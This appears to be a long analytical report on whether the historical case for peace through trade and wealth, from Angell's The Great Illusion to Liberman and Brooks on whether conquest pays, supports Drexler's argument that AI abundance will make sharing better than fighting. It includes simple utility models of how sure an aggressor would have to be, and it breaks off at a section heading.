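# Peace through trade and wealth as a precedent for optimism about AI abundance

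## What the two claims are and what they assume

The AI abundance argument is the claim that growth driven by artificial intelligence will be so large that states gain more by sharing it peacefully than by fighting for a bigger share. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) made this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, where he asked his audience to imagine the world with a thousand times its present resources. A state that took nearly all of them would be only slightly better off, by its own standards, than one that settled for a reasonable share, and it would have risked a ruinous fight to get them. He thought policies that contemplate fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd.

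The commercial peace thesis, which some call the interdependence peace, is much older. It holds that trade between two states makes war between them less likely. *Economic Interdependence and the First World War* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2011) lays out the usual reasoning, which is that war disrupts the trade and forces each side to turn to less profitable partners. A government that foresees this has one more reason to settle the dispute.

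The two claims are worth comparing because both hold that peace has become more beneficial than war and that governments will recognize this, even if their leaders become no kinder. Nobody has yet seen AI abundance, so the nearest thing to evidence about the AI claim is the trade claim's long record of wars and near-wars. How much we can learn from that record depends on why trade sometimes failed to prevent war. If the gains from trade were too small, AI might succeed where trade did not, but if the cause was what leaders feared or wanted, larger gains may not help much.

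### From "reciprocally dependent" to "too much of our stuff"

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that commerce naturally inclines nations to peace. The peace he had in mind rested mainly on trading nations' need for each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He also thought commerce softened manners, because it lets people compare their own customs with those of others. But he did not think it made individuals generous, and he complained that people in the most commercial countries put a price even on small acts of humanity.

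Paine was bolder in *Rights of Man* (1792). He wrote that commerce would "extirpate the system of war" if governments let it spread as far as it could. Nature had scattered useful materials around the world, and trade was a cheaper way of getting them than fighting. He also saw that a trading nation hurts itself by ruining its customers, so England would ruin her own commerce if she destroyed that of every other country.

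In the nineteenth century the idea became a political programme. Richard Cobden, the British politician who campaigned for free trade, wrote that England's machinery had placed Europe and America in "absolute and inextricable dependence on each other" (quoted in Liberty Fund, 2015). In a speech excerpted in *A Cobden Digest on Free Trade*, he compared free trade to gravitation, a force that would draw people together across race, creed and language, and he expected the material gain to be the smallest part of the benefit. Unlike Paine, he thought trade would change what people want as well as what war costs them. The AI abundance argument relies almost entirely on the cost of war.

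Ivan Bloch was a Warsaw banker who spent eight years studying modern warfare. His *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgement of a six-volume work, held that war between great powers had become impossible on military, economic and political grounds. He excluded colonial expeditions and what he called frontier brawls. He argued that weapons had become too deadly for armies to close with each other, and that the economies behind the armies could not bear the strain. One of his diagrams showed how many days each of the chief European countries would lack food in wartime. Trade matters in his argument mainly as a weakness, because a country that relies on imported food cannot fight for long.

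A decade later the British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable. The whole tradition is still associated with his name, partly because war broke out in 1914. The idea came back with the long peace among rich countries after 1945. In *The Rise of the Trading State*, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance distinguished "trading states", which seek wealth through commerce, from "territorial states", which seek it through military expansion. *Trade and Warfare in Cross-Cultural Perspective* summarises his view as being that high interdependence favours peace by making trade more profitable than invasion. He also considered a tolerable balance of power necessary to keep the trading system going, as Kirkus Reviews noted in 1985. His examples included Japan and West Germany, but both lived under American military protection, so it is hard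 to know how much of their peacefulness to credit to trade.

The most quoted modern version concerns the United States and China. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the two were unlikely to fight, for reasons unrelated to morality: the Chinese "make too much of our stuff", and Americans owe them too much money. An essay in E-International Relations argues that this is too simple, for reasons discussed below. The general thesis still has advocates. *Make trade, not war*, a 2025 opinion piece by Michel Kelly-Gagnon and Sam Bonnett from a Canadian think tank, warns that tariffs between Canada and the United States put more than money at risk, though it grants that troops clashing on that border seems fanciful.

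### What the terms mean

Many writers use "economic interdependence" to mean a lot of trade. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, separated two meanings that scholars had run together. The first, called sensitivity, is that events in one economy affect the other, as when a price rise in one country pushes up prices next door. The second, called vulnerability, is that each country relies on the relationship for something it could not easily do without. Baldwin argued that vulnerability is the older and more ordinary meaning in world affairs, citing a seventeenth-century phrase about depending on foreign countries for hemp. He added that words such as "inextricable" usually signal that a writer has vulnerability in mind, as Cobden did by that test.

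The commercial peace thesis assumes that trading partners are vulnerable to losing each other's trade. This report therefore uses "economic interdependence" to mean a relation in which breaking economic ties would be costly to both sides. The volume of trade is a poor measure of that cost. Suppose a country buys $10 billion of wheat a year from a neighbour and could get the same wheat elsewhere for $10.5 billion. Breaking that tie would cost it $0.5 billion a year. If it also buys $1 billion of a component that nobody else makes, and factories producing $50 billion of goods would stop without that component, the smaller trade creates far more dependence.

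The opportunity cost of war is the trade, investment and growth that a state gives up by fighting. It adds to the direct losses of lives, money and cities. Bloch worried mostly about direct losses and Paine mostly about lost trade. Drexler counts both, but his argument differs from theirs in the size of the opportunity cost, which would include most of a thousandfold expansion.

Researchers who study trade and conflict statistically usually ask whether pairs of states that trade more have fewer conflicts. They call a pair of states a dyad, and one pair in one year a dyad-year, so France and Germany from 1900 to 1909 make up ten dyad-years. Because full-scale wars are rare, they mostly count militarized interstate disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force between states. A warning shot from a naval patrol can count. Most of these disputes fall far short of war, so a finding that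 trade reduces them does not by itself show that trade prevents great wars.

The capitalist peace is a broader thesis than the commercial peace. It holds that economic development, open capital markets or economies built on contracts make war less likely, whether or not the two states trade much with each other. Writers do not always distinguish the two (Gartzke and Lupu treat the labels as near-synonyms), but the difference matters a good deal for AI. Two countries can grow rich while buying little from each other, and two poor countries can depend heavily on trade with each other.

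The AI abundance argument is mostly about wealth. Drexler's thousandfold increase comes from automation and cheap energy, and does not require the United States to sell anything to China. A country loses a customer when a trading partner is ruined, but it may lose nothing when war ruins a rich country it doesn't trade with, unless the war reaches it too. The argument is therefore closer to the capitalist peace than to Cobden's case for trade, and evidence that bilateral trade calms rivals bears on it only indirectly.

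### Four premises

Both claims need four things to be true, or at least true enough.

1. War destroys more than it wins.
2. Leaders know this.
3. Leaders put wealth above security, status and ideology.
4. No side expects to be overpowered if it keeps the peace.

The first premise has to be that whichever side might start a war would, on average, lose more than it gained. It isn't enough that nearly every war leaves the world as a whole poorer, because a state deciding whether to attack looks at its own share. Suppose two states hold 50 units of wealth each, and a war would destroy 10 of the 100 and give the winner 80% of what remains. The winner would end with 72 units and the loser with 18. At even odds each state can expect 45, less than the 50 it has, so neither should attack. But a state that is sure of winning should attack, because it would gain 22 units even though the war destroys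 10 overall.

The trade version also assumes that war cuts trade, which it does not always do. According to the essay in E-International Relations, British insurers continued to cover enemy ships during the Anglo-Dutch wars and paid for the ones that British forces destroyed. The same essay cites a study by Charles Anderton and John Carter of 14 wars between major powers, in which trade fell in all but one case and then quickly returned to its earlier level. The study supports the assumption, but if trade recovers soon after the peace, the loss lasts for years rather than generations, and a government that expects a short war will give it little weight.

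The second premise concerns belief. Whether a government is deterred depends on whether it thinks war will stop its trade, even if it is wrong. This premise is weaker in the AI argument than in the trade argument, because people can already see trade, whereas leaders would have to believe in AI-driven growth before it arrives. Drexler accepts this. His 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which restates the case he made in a talk of the same title, makes the argument depend on the prospects being "understood in advance". Bloch also had trouble getting his conclusion accepted. When his interviewer asked whether military experts agreed that war had become impossible, he replied that this would be too much to expect, and that they accepted his facts but left the conclusion to others.

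Critics of the commercial peace most often dispute the third premise. Gartzke and Lupu note that many of them think governments decide on war for security and military reasons, and that economics matters far less. James Masterson's 2012 study of China and its neighbours, cited in the E-International Relations essay, found that economic interdependence went with better political relations but that the balance of power mattered much more. Status is a separate difficulty because it is a positional good. Its value lies in having more of it than others do, so growth cannot give everyone more. Drexler's essay accepts that great wealth would only partly soften rivalry over status, and it calls the value people place on power over others "problematic".

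The fourth premise gets the least attention. The essay on Pinker breaks the trade thesis into three assumptions (trade brings benefits that leaders value, conflict cuts trade, leaders weigh both before fighting), which roughly match the first three premises here. None of them deals with what a state fears will happen if it stays at peace. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, reviews a book by the political scientist Dale Copeland that puts this fear at the centre. Copeland argues that whether interdependence brings peace depends on trade expectations, meaning what leaders believe about future access to markets and materials. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to stay at peace, but one that expects a rival to cut it off may prefer to fight while it still can. Realists, who explain wars by power and insecurity, see dependence simply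 as a vulnerability, which states may try to escape by seizing what they need.

Abundance can make up for some weakness in the third premise, because a leader who cares about national glory ten times as much as about wealth may still choose peace if the wealth at stake is a thousand times larger. It does much less for the fourth, because a state that expects a stronger rival to dominate it in ten years also expects that rival to control the new wealth. Drexler answers that defences could become good enough for a poorer state to be safe beside a richer one, though he offers this as a conclusion that needs more investigation. The later sections test the four premises against formal models, the war of 1914, the statistical studies and recent rivalries.

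### "War is irrational" and "war will not happen"

Writers in this tradition often blur these two claims, and their readers blur them even more. Bloch is the clearest example. His editor put the word "impossible" in the title of the English edition, and Bloch used it freely himself. But he explained that any attempt at a great war would "result in suicide", which doesn't guarantee that nobody will attempt one. He even expected terrible bloodshed until people had learned from experience how deadly their weapons were.

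Calling a war "irrational" can mean three things. The war may be wasteful, in that both sides would have done better with a settlement they could have signed beforehand. It may be a bad bet for the government that starts it. Or it may be something no government will start. Most wars are wasteful, including many that the winners were glad to have fought. And governments make bad bets because they misjudge the odds, want something other than wealth, or think waiting would be worse. Higher expected losses from war do widen the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. *Interdependence*, a course text on conflict, concludes that this makes a compromise more likely but doesn't ensure one.

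The sensible form of both claims is therefore about probability, so a single war can count as evidence against them but cannot refute them. The essay on Pinker compares two imaginary worlds, one where the chance of war is 80% and another where trade has cut it to 10%. War is eight times as likely in the first world, so if a war breaks out, someone who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should now put the odds at eight to one for the first. The essay is wrong to conclude that the war gives no information about which world it was.

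Small annual risks of war also add up. As an illustration, if two rivals have a 1% chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war over fifty years is about 39%. If trade or wealth halved the annual risk, the fifty-year chance would fall to about 22%. That would be a large effect, but a government that then considered itself safe would still face that 22% chance of war.

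## Norman Angell's argument and whether conquest pays

In late 1909 the English-born writer Norman Angell published a long pamphlet, *Europe's Optical Illusion*. A year later he turned it into a book, *The Great Illusion*, which he kept revising until 1913. Angell (1910) set out to refute a belief he thought British and German patriots shared, that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power. If they were right, a strong country could enrich itself by conquering a weak one. Britain and Germany were competing to build battleships at the time, and each cited the danger from the other. Angell pointed out that a country needs defending only if somebody has a motive to attack it. If conquest could not make anyone richer, he thought, the main motive would disappear, and in time so would the need for the ships.

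### How the argument runs

Angell started from the division of labour. Where every homestead makes what it needs, a family is no poorer if its neighbours die. If the English could have killed all foreigners by magic in the time of the Danes, he wrote, they would presumably have been better off, but in his own day half the English would have starved. A miner who trades coal for wheat depends on the farmer to grow the wheat and to keep his promise to deliver it, and credit is built on such promises. The telegraph had tied the credit of London, New York, Paris and Berlin together so closely that a crisis in New York could raise the English bank rate to 7% and ruin businesses in England.

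Angell asked what would happen if a German army looted the Bank of England. The Bank was banker to all the other British banks, so depositors would run on every one of them and all would stop paying. Bills payable in London would become worthless to the foreigners who held them. Credit would become scarce everywhere and the price of securities would fall. German traders would suffer badly, because they had relied on London credit to build up their exports. Angell expected German trade to lose many times the value of the stolen gold, and German financiers to press their own government to respect British property.

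A British conqueror would do no better. Suppose the British fleet took Hamburg and the British government confiscated the port. Shares in the port's companies would become worthless, and so would the bonds paid from its revenue. German banks and insurers held those shares and bonds as collateral, so some would fail, and because they owed money in London, British firms would fail too. The British government would then want to repair or sell the port, but nobody would lend against it or buy it until the government had confirmed the original owners' titles.

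A conqueror who respects property avoids all this, but then he gets no booty. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and according to Angell no individual German obtained a mark's worth of Alsatian property. A critic in the *Daily Mail* valued the province at $330 million and thought it would have yielded France $40 million a year in taxes. Angell answered that it paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million, at the same rate per head as Prussia, and that Germany also had to pay to run it. He said the critic had forgotten that Germany annexed the owners along with the wealth, which he compared to multiplying by x and then dividing by x. He also said Londoners would be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

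An English accountant suggested to Angell a third possibility, that the Germans would force the British to work and take their earnings. Angell replied that British mills, railways and music halls made profits only because the British spent their wages there. If the conquerors stopped the spending, the profits would vanish, and if they allowed it, there would be nothing left to take. He anticipated an economist's objection that the conquerors could do the spending themselves, and answered that trade had become too complicated for anyone to steer. A German who sold cinema equipment to Glasgow could not count on newly enriched Germans to buy it, since they might prefer champagne and cigars. This is the weakest step in the book, because it shows that particular German firms might lose customers, but not that Germany as a whole would gain nothing.

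### Bond prices and the French indemnity

Angell's favourite evidence that armies did not protect wealth came from the bond market, where investors preferred to lend to countries with small armies. Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82. A three per cent bond pays 3 a year on a face value of 100, so Belgium could borrow at about 3.1% and Germany at about 3.7%. Norway had hardly any army, and its three and a half per cents stood at 102, a yield of 3.4%, while those of Russia, which had an army of about four million, stood at 81, a yield of 4.3%.

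These prices show that a country could be rich and creditworthy without military power, which was enough to refute the claim that trade follows the battleship. They are much weaker evidence about conquest. A bond's price reflects how much a government has borrowed and whether lenders expect it to pay, and Angell granted that small states were spared part of the cost of armaments. Lenders may also have trusted the treaties that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Angell replied that militarists couldn't make this argument because they called treaties waste paper. His reply was fair, but it didn't settle what Belgian bonds would be worth after an invasion. Angell thought he knew the answer, and wrote that "Belgium, politically, might disappear to-morrow; her wealth would remain practically unchanged."

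The hardest fact for Angell to explain was the indemnity of about a billion dollars that Germany had exacted from France after the war of 1870–71. The statistician Robert Giffen had estimated in 1872 that the war cost France $3.5 billion and left Germany with a net gain of $870 million. Angell rewrote his chapter on the indemnity for the 1913 edition, arguing that Giffen's estimate left out most of the costs. France enlarged its army, so Germany had to add at least 100,000 men to its own and keep them for forty years, at a cost of at least another billion dollars. The inflow of money raised German prices, which hurt exporters, and fed a speculative boom that ended in a crash. Between 1872 and 1877, deposits in German state savings banks fell by about 20% while French deposits rose by about 20%. Bismarck told the Reichstag in 1879 that France was bearing the bad times better than Germany.

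The point about the army is good, since a victor has to live next to the country it has robbed. The rest doesn't prove as much as Angell wanted. The financial crisis of 1873 also struck Vienna and New York, which had received no indemnity, and Germany still gained the money even if it spent it badly. Angell thought that credit made wealth impossible to seize, but France paid the enormous sum quickly, largely by borrowing from investors through bonds. His own conclusion about the indemnity, that Germany "would probably have been better without it", was milder than his chapter titles.

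### Futile, but still likely

In the preface to the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion*, Angell stated that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Many people nonetheless remember him as the man who announced that war had become impossible and was proved wrong in 1914. Alex de Waal corrects this in the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, writing that Angell considered war irrational and blamed it on naive beliefs that most people held.

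Angell also expected danger for as long as people believed that conquest was profitable. He wrote that the enemy's view of his own interest is what counts, even if that view is mistaken. He therefore would not have cut the British war budget "by a single sovereign" while European opinion stayed as it was. But he thought that if both sides did nothing but arm, they would end up at war. His example was the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, who wanted Germany to attack some of its enemies before they were ready. If those enemies responded by arming, Germans who had disagreed with Bernhardi would fall silent, and a policy that had been wrong at first would begin to look right.

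Angell wanted to change opinion alongside the arming. He told the story of a bank in a western mining town that robbers kept attacking because it held gold for the miners' wages. When the mining company began to pay by cheque, the bank no longer held the gold and the attacks stopped. He thought that teaching Europeans that conquest brought no loot would protect them in the same way, and far more cheaply than battleships.

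Some of Angell's contemporaries did predict that the great war would not come. David Starr Jordan, an American biologist and the first president of Stanford University, wrote of the always-threatening general European war in *What Shall We Say* (1913), "We shall say that it will never come." He added that it was, humanly speaking, impossible. He allowed that weak and reckless men could still start it, and that some "half-crazed archduke" or harassed minister might give the signal half-unknowingly, but he concluded that, accidents aside, people should expect no war. The events of 1914 refuted Jordan's forecast, but the outbreak of a war could not refute Angell's claim, which was about what the winner would get.

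The confusion started well before 1914, and Angell's vocabulary contributed to it. He called confiscation and tribute "impossible", which a hasty reader could easily take to mean that war was impossible. He also quoted, without objecting, a French writer who gave financial solidarity much of the credit for preventing a Franco-German war over Morocco. When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912, Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, mocked people who claimed that "the danger of war has become an illusion". The *Review of Reviews* ran an article called "The Debacle of Norman Angell" and accused him of lulling rich countries to sleep. He replied in the press and in a short book, *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), explaining that he had called the benefits of war an illusion, not its likelihood.

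A writer in The Spectator (1916) gave a hostile but roughly accurate summary of Angell's view, that nations ought never to go to war because they can gain nothing by it. A cruder version lasted longer, partly because it makes a better story. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962) presents Angell as having reasoned that because war no longer paid, no nation would be foolish enough to start one, an inference he never drew.

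### What occupiers have taken

The historical record is against Angell's claim that conquest cannot pay. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, Nazi Germany's conquests in Europe, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe after 1945. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from a modern industrial society.

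Angell had expected Belgium's wealth to survive conquest untouched. From December 1914 Germany levied 40 million francs a month on the part of Belgium it occupied, later raised to 60 million. It also deported Belgian workers and dismantled factories. In 1940 Germany did the same on a larger scale in France. At first it charged the French government 400 million francs a day, nominally to maintain the occupying troops but far more than they cost. That came to 146 billion francs a year, roughly a third of France's prewar annual income.

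The German occupation levy on France avoided the trap that Angell had described, because the Germans did not need to loot the Bank of France. They made the French state pay, the Bank of France advanced the money, and German buyers spent the francs in French shops and factories at an exchange rate that favoured the mark. French factory owners kept their titles and were paid for their goods. The cost fell on French taxpayers and on everyone whose francs were losing value. Angell had written that no modern government knew how to draw wealth out of one territory for the profit of people in another, but an occupation levy does this.

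By 1940 Germany also no longer faced the penalty Angell had relied on. In his story, German financiers stop the looting because they depend on London's credit, but Germany was already at war with Britain and had little access to British credit left to lose. The threat of financial ruin restrains a conqueror only if he still needs the markets his conquest disrupts.

Angell noted that a railway strike could threaten an English county with famine within 48 hours, and he took this as a sign of how damaging it had become to disrupt modern life. In Liberman's explanation of why extraction worked, this vulnerability also gives an occupier a means of control. People in an industrial city depend on wages, rations, coal and trains, and whoever controls these can make them work. Rich societies also produce much more than they need to survive, so there is more to take, and factory owners often cooperate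 rather than see their plants close. But Liberman thought the conqueror had to be willing to use repression, and that a government reluctant to use it would get much less.

Returns varied widely in the other cases. When France occupied the Ruhr, German miners and officials refused to cooperate for most of 1923, and France got little coal. After the German government called off the resistance, the mine owners agreed to resume deliveries. The Soviet Union took large amounts of machinery and reparations from East Germany in the first years after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling fuel to its satellites below the world price, and the empire had become much less profitable.

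Angell ran together two questions, whether an occupier can profit from a conquered country and whether that profit repays the cost of the war. Suppose a conquered country produces 100 units a year and its people need 50 to live and work. If occupation cuts its output to 75 and the garrison costs 5, the occupier can take 20 units a year. If the war cost 40 units, the conquest pays for itself in two years. If it cost 400, it takes twenty years, provided nobody drives the occupier out first. Germany's quick victory over France in 1940 resembled the cheaper case, but the same government's wider war ended in Germany's destruction despite the large return on that conquest.

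### Brooks on dispersed production

Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, replied to Liberman in a 1999 article, *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, and later in a book, *Producing Security* (2005). He accepted that conquest had often paid in the past, but argued that the most advanced economies had changed since Liberman's cases in ways that make conquering them less profitable.

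Multinational companies now spread the stages of production over many countries, so whoever conquers one of them gets only a fragment, perhaps a plant that makes a single component and cannot run without parts and designs from elsewhere. More of the value also now lies in what people know. An occupier can force a miner to dig and can count the coal, but it is much harder to force an engineer to have good ideas, and engineers can emigrate. The repression that Liberman thought necessary would also restrict the travel and communication that innovation depends on, and foreign companies would stop bringing in capital and technology.

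This supports part of Angell's conclusion for a different reason. Angell argued that a conqueror loses because the damage spreads home through the banks, whereas Brooks argues that the captured territory produces much less than it did before. Brooks's mechanism is stronger in one respect, because it applies even to a conqueror who has already cut himself off from world markets.

Brooks limited his claim to the advanced economies and did not expect globalised production to pacify developing countries in the same way. Oil fields, mines and farmland stay where they are, and an occupier needs few willing engineers to exploit them. Chip plants are harder to exploit because they depend on foreign suppliers and scarce skills. The evidence for his claim is indirect, since nobody has conquered and held an economy of the kind he describes. A government might also want a place for its position, or to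 deny it to a rival, and would then care little about how much it produced.

### Which parts survive

Angell's claim that a war between great industrial powers would be a bad bargain even for the victors has held up best. The First World War impoverished most of the countries that won it. In *The Fruits of Victory* (1921), Angell reprinted a notice in which the *Daily News* called him a prophet whose prophecies had come true. A reviewer in The Spectator (1921) was less friendly and summed up the book as "I told you so!", but still thought one could share some of his views about what the war had left behind. The war's outcome does not support the general rule that Angell drew from his claim, because small or quick wars can be cheap.

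The claim that a conqueror can take nothing is false as a general rule. The conquests of Belgium and France disproved it within about thirty years of the book's publication. If Brooks is right, a narrower version may be true of economies that depend on dispersed production and skilled people, but it rests on features of those economies that Angell did not describe. Angell also asked only whether conquest would make the ordinary German or Englishman better off. A government that wants steel and trucks for its next campaign may be satisfied with loot that never reaches its citizens.

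Everything practical in the book depended on the hope that teaching would change policy. Angell compared the belief in profitable conquest to the belief in witches. Learned judges had once sent people to their deaths for witchcraft, he argued, and a modern schoolboy knew better because he had two or three basic facts straight. By 1913 the book had gone through many printings and appeared in more than a dozen languages, and the French Colonial Ministry had reprinted a large part of one chapter in an official report, but war came the next year. Four or five years is a short time to test such an idea, and Angell could fairly say that barely dozens of people had worked on public opinion while millions had worked on armaments.

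But Angell's own writing suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. He described a French party leader who agreed with him completely but could do nothing, because if he acted before his party was ready he would lose his place to someone with a more closed mind. After the war Angell wrote of governments that had to adopt damaging policies, including exacting indemnities, to satisfy voters or to keep an opposition from exploiting public anger. Some of those ministers understood the economics well enough. Drexler's condition that people must understand the gains from AI in advance faces the same difficulty, since leaders can understand the gains and still lack the freedom to act on them. Fear is another obstacle. Bernhardi's case for striking early did not depend on profit, so showing that conquest was unprofitable would not have answered it.

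## The argument that AI abundance removes reasons to fight

Angell tried to show that a conqueror would find nothing worth keeping. Eric Drexler accepts that the winner of a fight might keep a great deal, but argues that sharing would have left the winner almost as well off. Liberman's evidence that occupiers can extract wealth therefore does little to weaken Drexler's argument. His argument depends on a forecast that AI will bring enormous growth soon and an assumption that each extra unit of wealth matters less to governments than the last.

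### Growing by half and growing a thousandfold

Drexler wants futures in which almost everyone would be far better off than today, and he calls them "Paretotopian". Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Drexler begins with two actors, A and B, who might be people, companies or states. Each holds half of a fixed stock of resources, set at 1, so A can gain only what B loses. He then lets the stock grow by 50%. Both can now gain, but they still have plenty to fight over. If A takes 90% of the new total of 1.5, A ends with 1.35 and B with 0.15, less than a third of what B had before the growth. B would have done better if A had taken all the growth and left B its original 0.5.

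With a thousandfold expansion, this order flips. If A takes 90%, B still gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with, but if A takes all the growth, B gains nothing. Drexler pointed out this switch in his 2018 talk and concluded that one party could take a large share and everyone would still be far ahead.

He also assumes that actors value resources roughly logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to them. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

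The speed of growth matters too. In the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler gives 3.5% a year as the usual rate of world growth. At that rate, the world economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. No government plans two centuries ahead, so in practice governments have only ever faced the smaller expansion. Drexler thinks AI could make the thousandfold expansion happen soon enough for governments to consider it in their decisions.

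The last step in the argument is that competing for a larger share risks a ruinous fight. The extra is worth so little compared with that risk that a state's best policy is to aim for a division the others will accept as roughly fair.

### How sure an aggressor would have to be

Drexler gives no figures for the risk, but a small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 and the total is about to grow to T. If they share, each gets half of T. If A attempts a grab and succeeds, it gets 90% of T, and if it fails, it keeps only the 0.5 it started with. Call A's chance of success p. With logarithmic utility the grab is the better bet when

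p × ln(0.9T) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5T),

which simplifies to p > ln(T) / ln(1.8T).

A needs a success chance above about 41% when the total grows to 1.5, and above about 92% when it grows to 1,000. In the larger case, A would be risking the 1,000-fold gain it gets by sharing for a chance at an 1,800-fold gain.

The result is weaker if A values every unit equally (linear utility). The thresholds are then about 29% and 56%, and the second hardly rises further however large the total becomes, so A would risk even a thousandfold gain on odds only slightly better than even.

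Now suppose that A cares only about its share of the total, because share determines who can coerce whom. If a failed grab leaves A with 10% of the total, A needs a 50% chance of success to justify the attempt whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000, so expansion doesn't change the threshold. If the fight stops growth for both sides, A still holds half after failing, so any chance of success justifies the attempt. Expansion does restrain A if B collects all the growth after A fails, because A's share then shrinks to almost nothing. The thresholds in that case are the same as with linear utility.

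How much A loses if a grab fails matters as much as what A wants. If failure leaves A with 0.05 instead of 0.5, because the war wrecks its cities, an A with logarithmic utility needs an 82% chance of success in the small case, and the thousandfold expansion raises this only to 94%.

| What A values, and what a failed grab leaves it | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, 0.5 units left | 29% | 56% |
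| Logarithmic utility, 0.5 units left | 41% | 92% |
| Logarithmic utility, 0.05 units left | 82% | 94% |
| Share only, 10% of the total left | 50% | 50% |

Between nuclear powers, then, abundance may add little to the restraint that the weapons already provide. It should add most where a state would lose little if its attempt failed, for example in a quiet effort to sabotage a rival's AI programme or corner a resource.

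The example treats p as given, but A's chance of success depends on whether B resists. In the small case, giving in would leave B with 0.15, so B would rather fight and end up with 0.5. In the thousandfold case, giving in leaves B with 100. If resisting could either win back its half or drop it to 0.5, a B with logarithmic utility should resist only if it is more than 77% sure of winning. So the diminishing returns that make A less greedy also make B less willing to resist, and if A realizes this, it may put its chance of success above 92%. Drexler's argument needs governments to resist even at a loss, as they often do in practice, out of pride or to discourage the next demand.

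### Judging from today's position

Drexler writes in the essay that a thousandfold expansion makes the difference in perceived value between 50% and 90% of the total "relatively small". Under logarithmic utility, that difference is the same for every total T, because ln(0.9T) − ln(0.5T) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59. The threshold in the example rises because sharing becomes worth much more, 6.9 above the starting position instead of 0.41. That discourages a risky grab, but an A that was certain to succeed would want the extra 40% exactly as much as before.

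Drexler answers this problem in a footnote. He imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario the income either stays the same or doubles, and in the other it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. The logarithmic model values both doublings equally, but most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their life. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which one looks at it. For a leader looking ahead from today, half of a total a thousand times today's and 90% of it are both fantastic wealth, and the gap between them shrinks in absolute terms as well.

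Economists use an index of relative risk aversion to measure how fast extra wealth loses its value, and logarithmic utility corresponds to an index of 1. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people's index is usually above 1, and that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the gap in utility between half and 90% of the total is about sixteen times smaller when the total is 1,000 than when it is 1, and A would need a success chance of about 99% rather than 46%. This supports a similar conclusion to Drexler's, though he doubts that any single fixed scale fits.

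The footnote answers the objection only if decision-makers face a single choice. Drexler acknowledges this, writing that they must face what is in effect one step and that a series of incremental decisions is not the same. A thousandfold expansion takes about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. A government that considered only the next expansion would face the 41% threshold every time. By the tenth, it would also be used to being rich, and would judge the expansion from that level of wealth rather than today's.

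His example is also about personal consumption. A person can run out of things worth buying, but a government can always buy more satellites and submarines, and it usually judges how many it needs by counting its rival's. For military spending, the table row where A values only its share may be more accurate than the logarithmic rows.

### Milder versions

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can do research compresses a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Technological progress has raised average incomes by about 1% a year, so a century of it would multiply them by roughly 2.7. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots and AI workers could add dramatically more. If total resources grew only 2.7-fold, the logarithmic threshold in the example would be 63%, which is well below 92% but would still deter many gambles.

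MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the United States and China to compete by default for a larger share of the world's resources, perhaps by sabotaging each other. They argue that a smaller fraction of an enormous total could be more than either country should expect from winning. They limit this claim to cases in which cooperation leads to abundance. If a race produced the same growth, a country that cooperated would give up part of its share and get nothing in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that the gains could end up in a few hands, and that entrenched interests could persuade governments to restrict growth.

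They also suggest that the two countries make a deal before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The winner would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. In their example, each side prefers a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. These are worth the same to an actor with linear utility, so the deal's appeal comes entirely from diminishing returns. But once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honour it once it is stronger.

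Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the best-known public advocate of AI abundance. He told the Guardian that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*). PC Gamer quotes him from the same interview as expecting a world where "things don't have to be zero-sum", provided that the gains are fairly distributed, which he called "more of a political question". But states would be fighting over that distribution, so his proviso assumes that the dispute is already settled. A TIME profile of Hassabis gives a more ambitious version, in which conflicts over scarce resources dissipate and an era of peace follows.

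Hassabis expects a turbulent transition lasting about a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026). At an event covered by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said the technology was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, made worse by geopolitical rivalry. Drexler at least offers a reason why rivals in that position might prefer to share, while Hassabis's remarks about abundance describe the situation after they have done so.

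### What stays scarce

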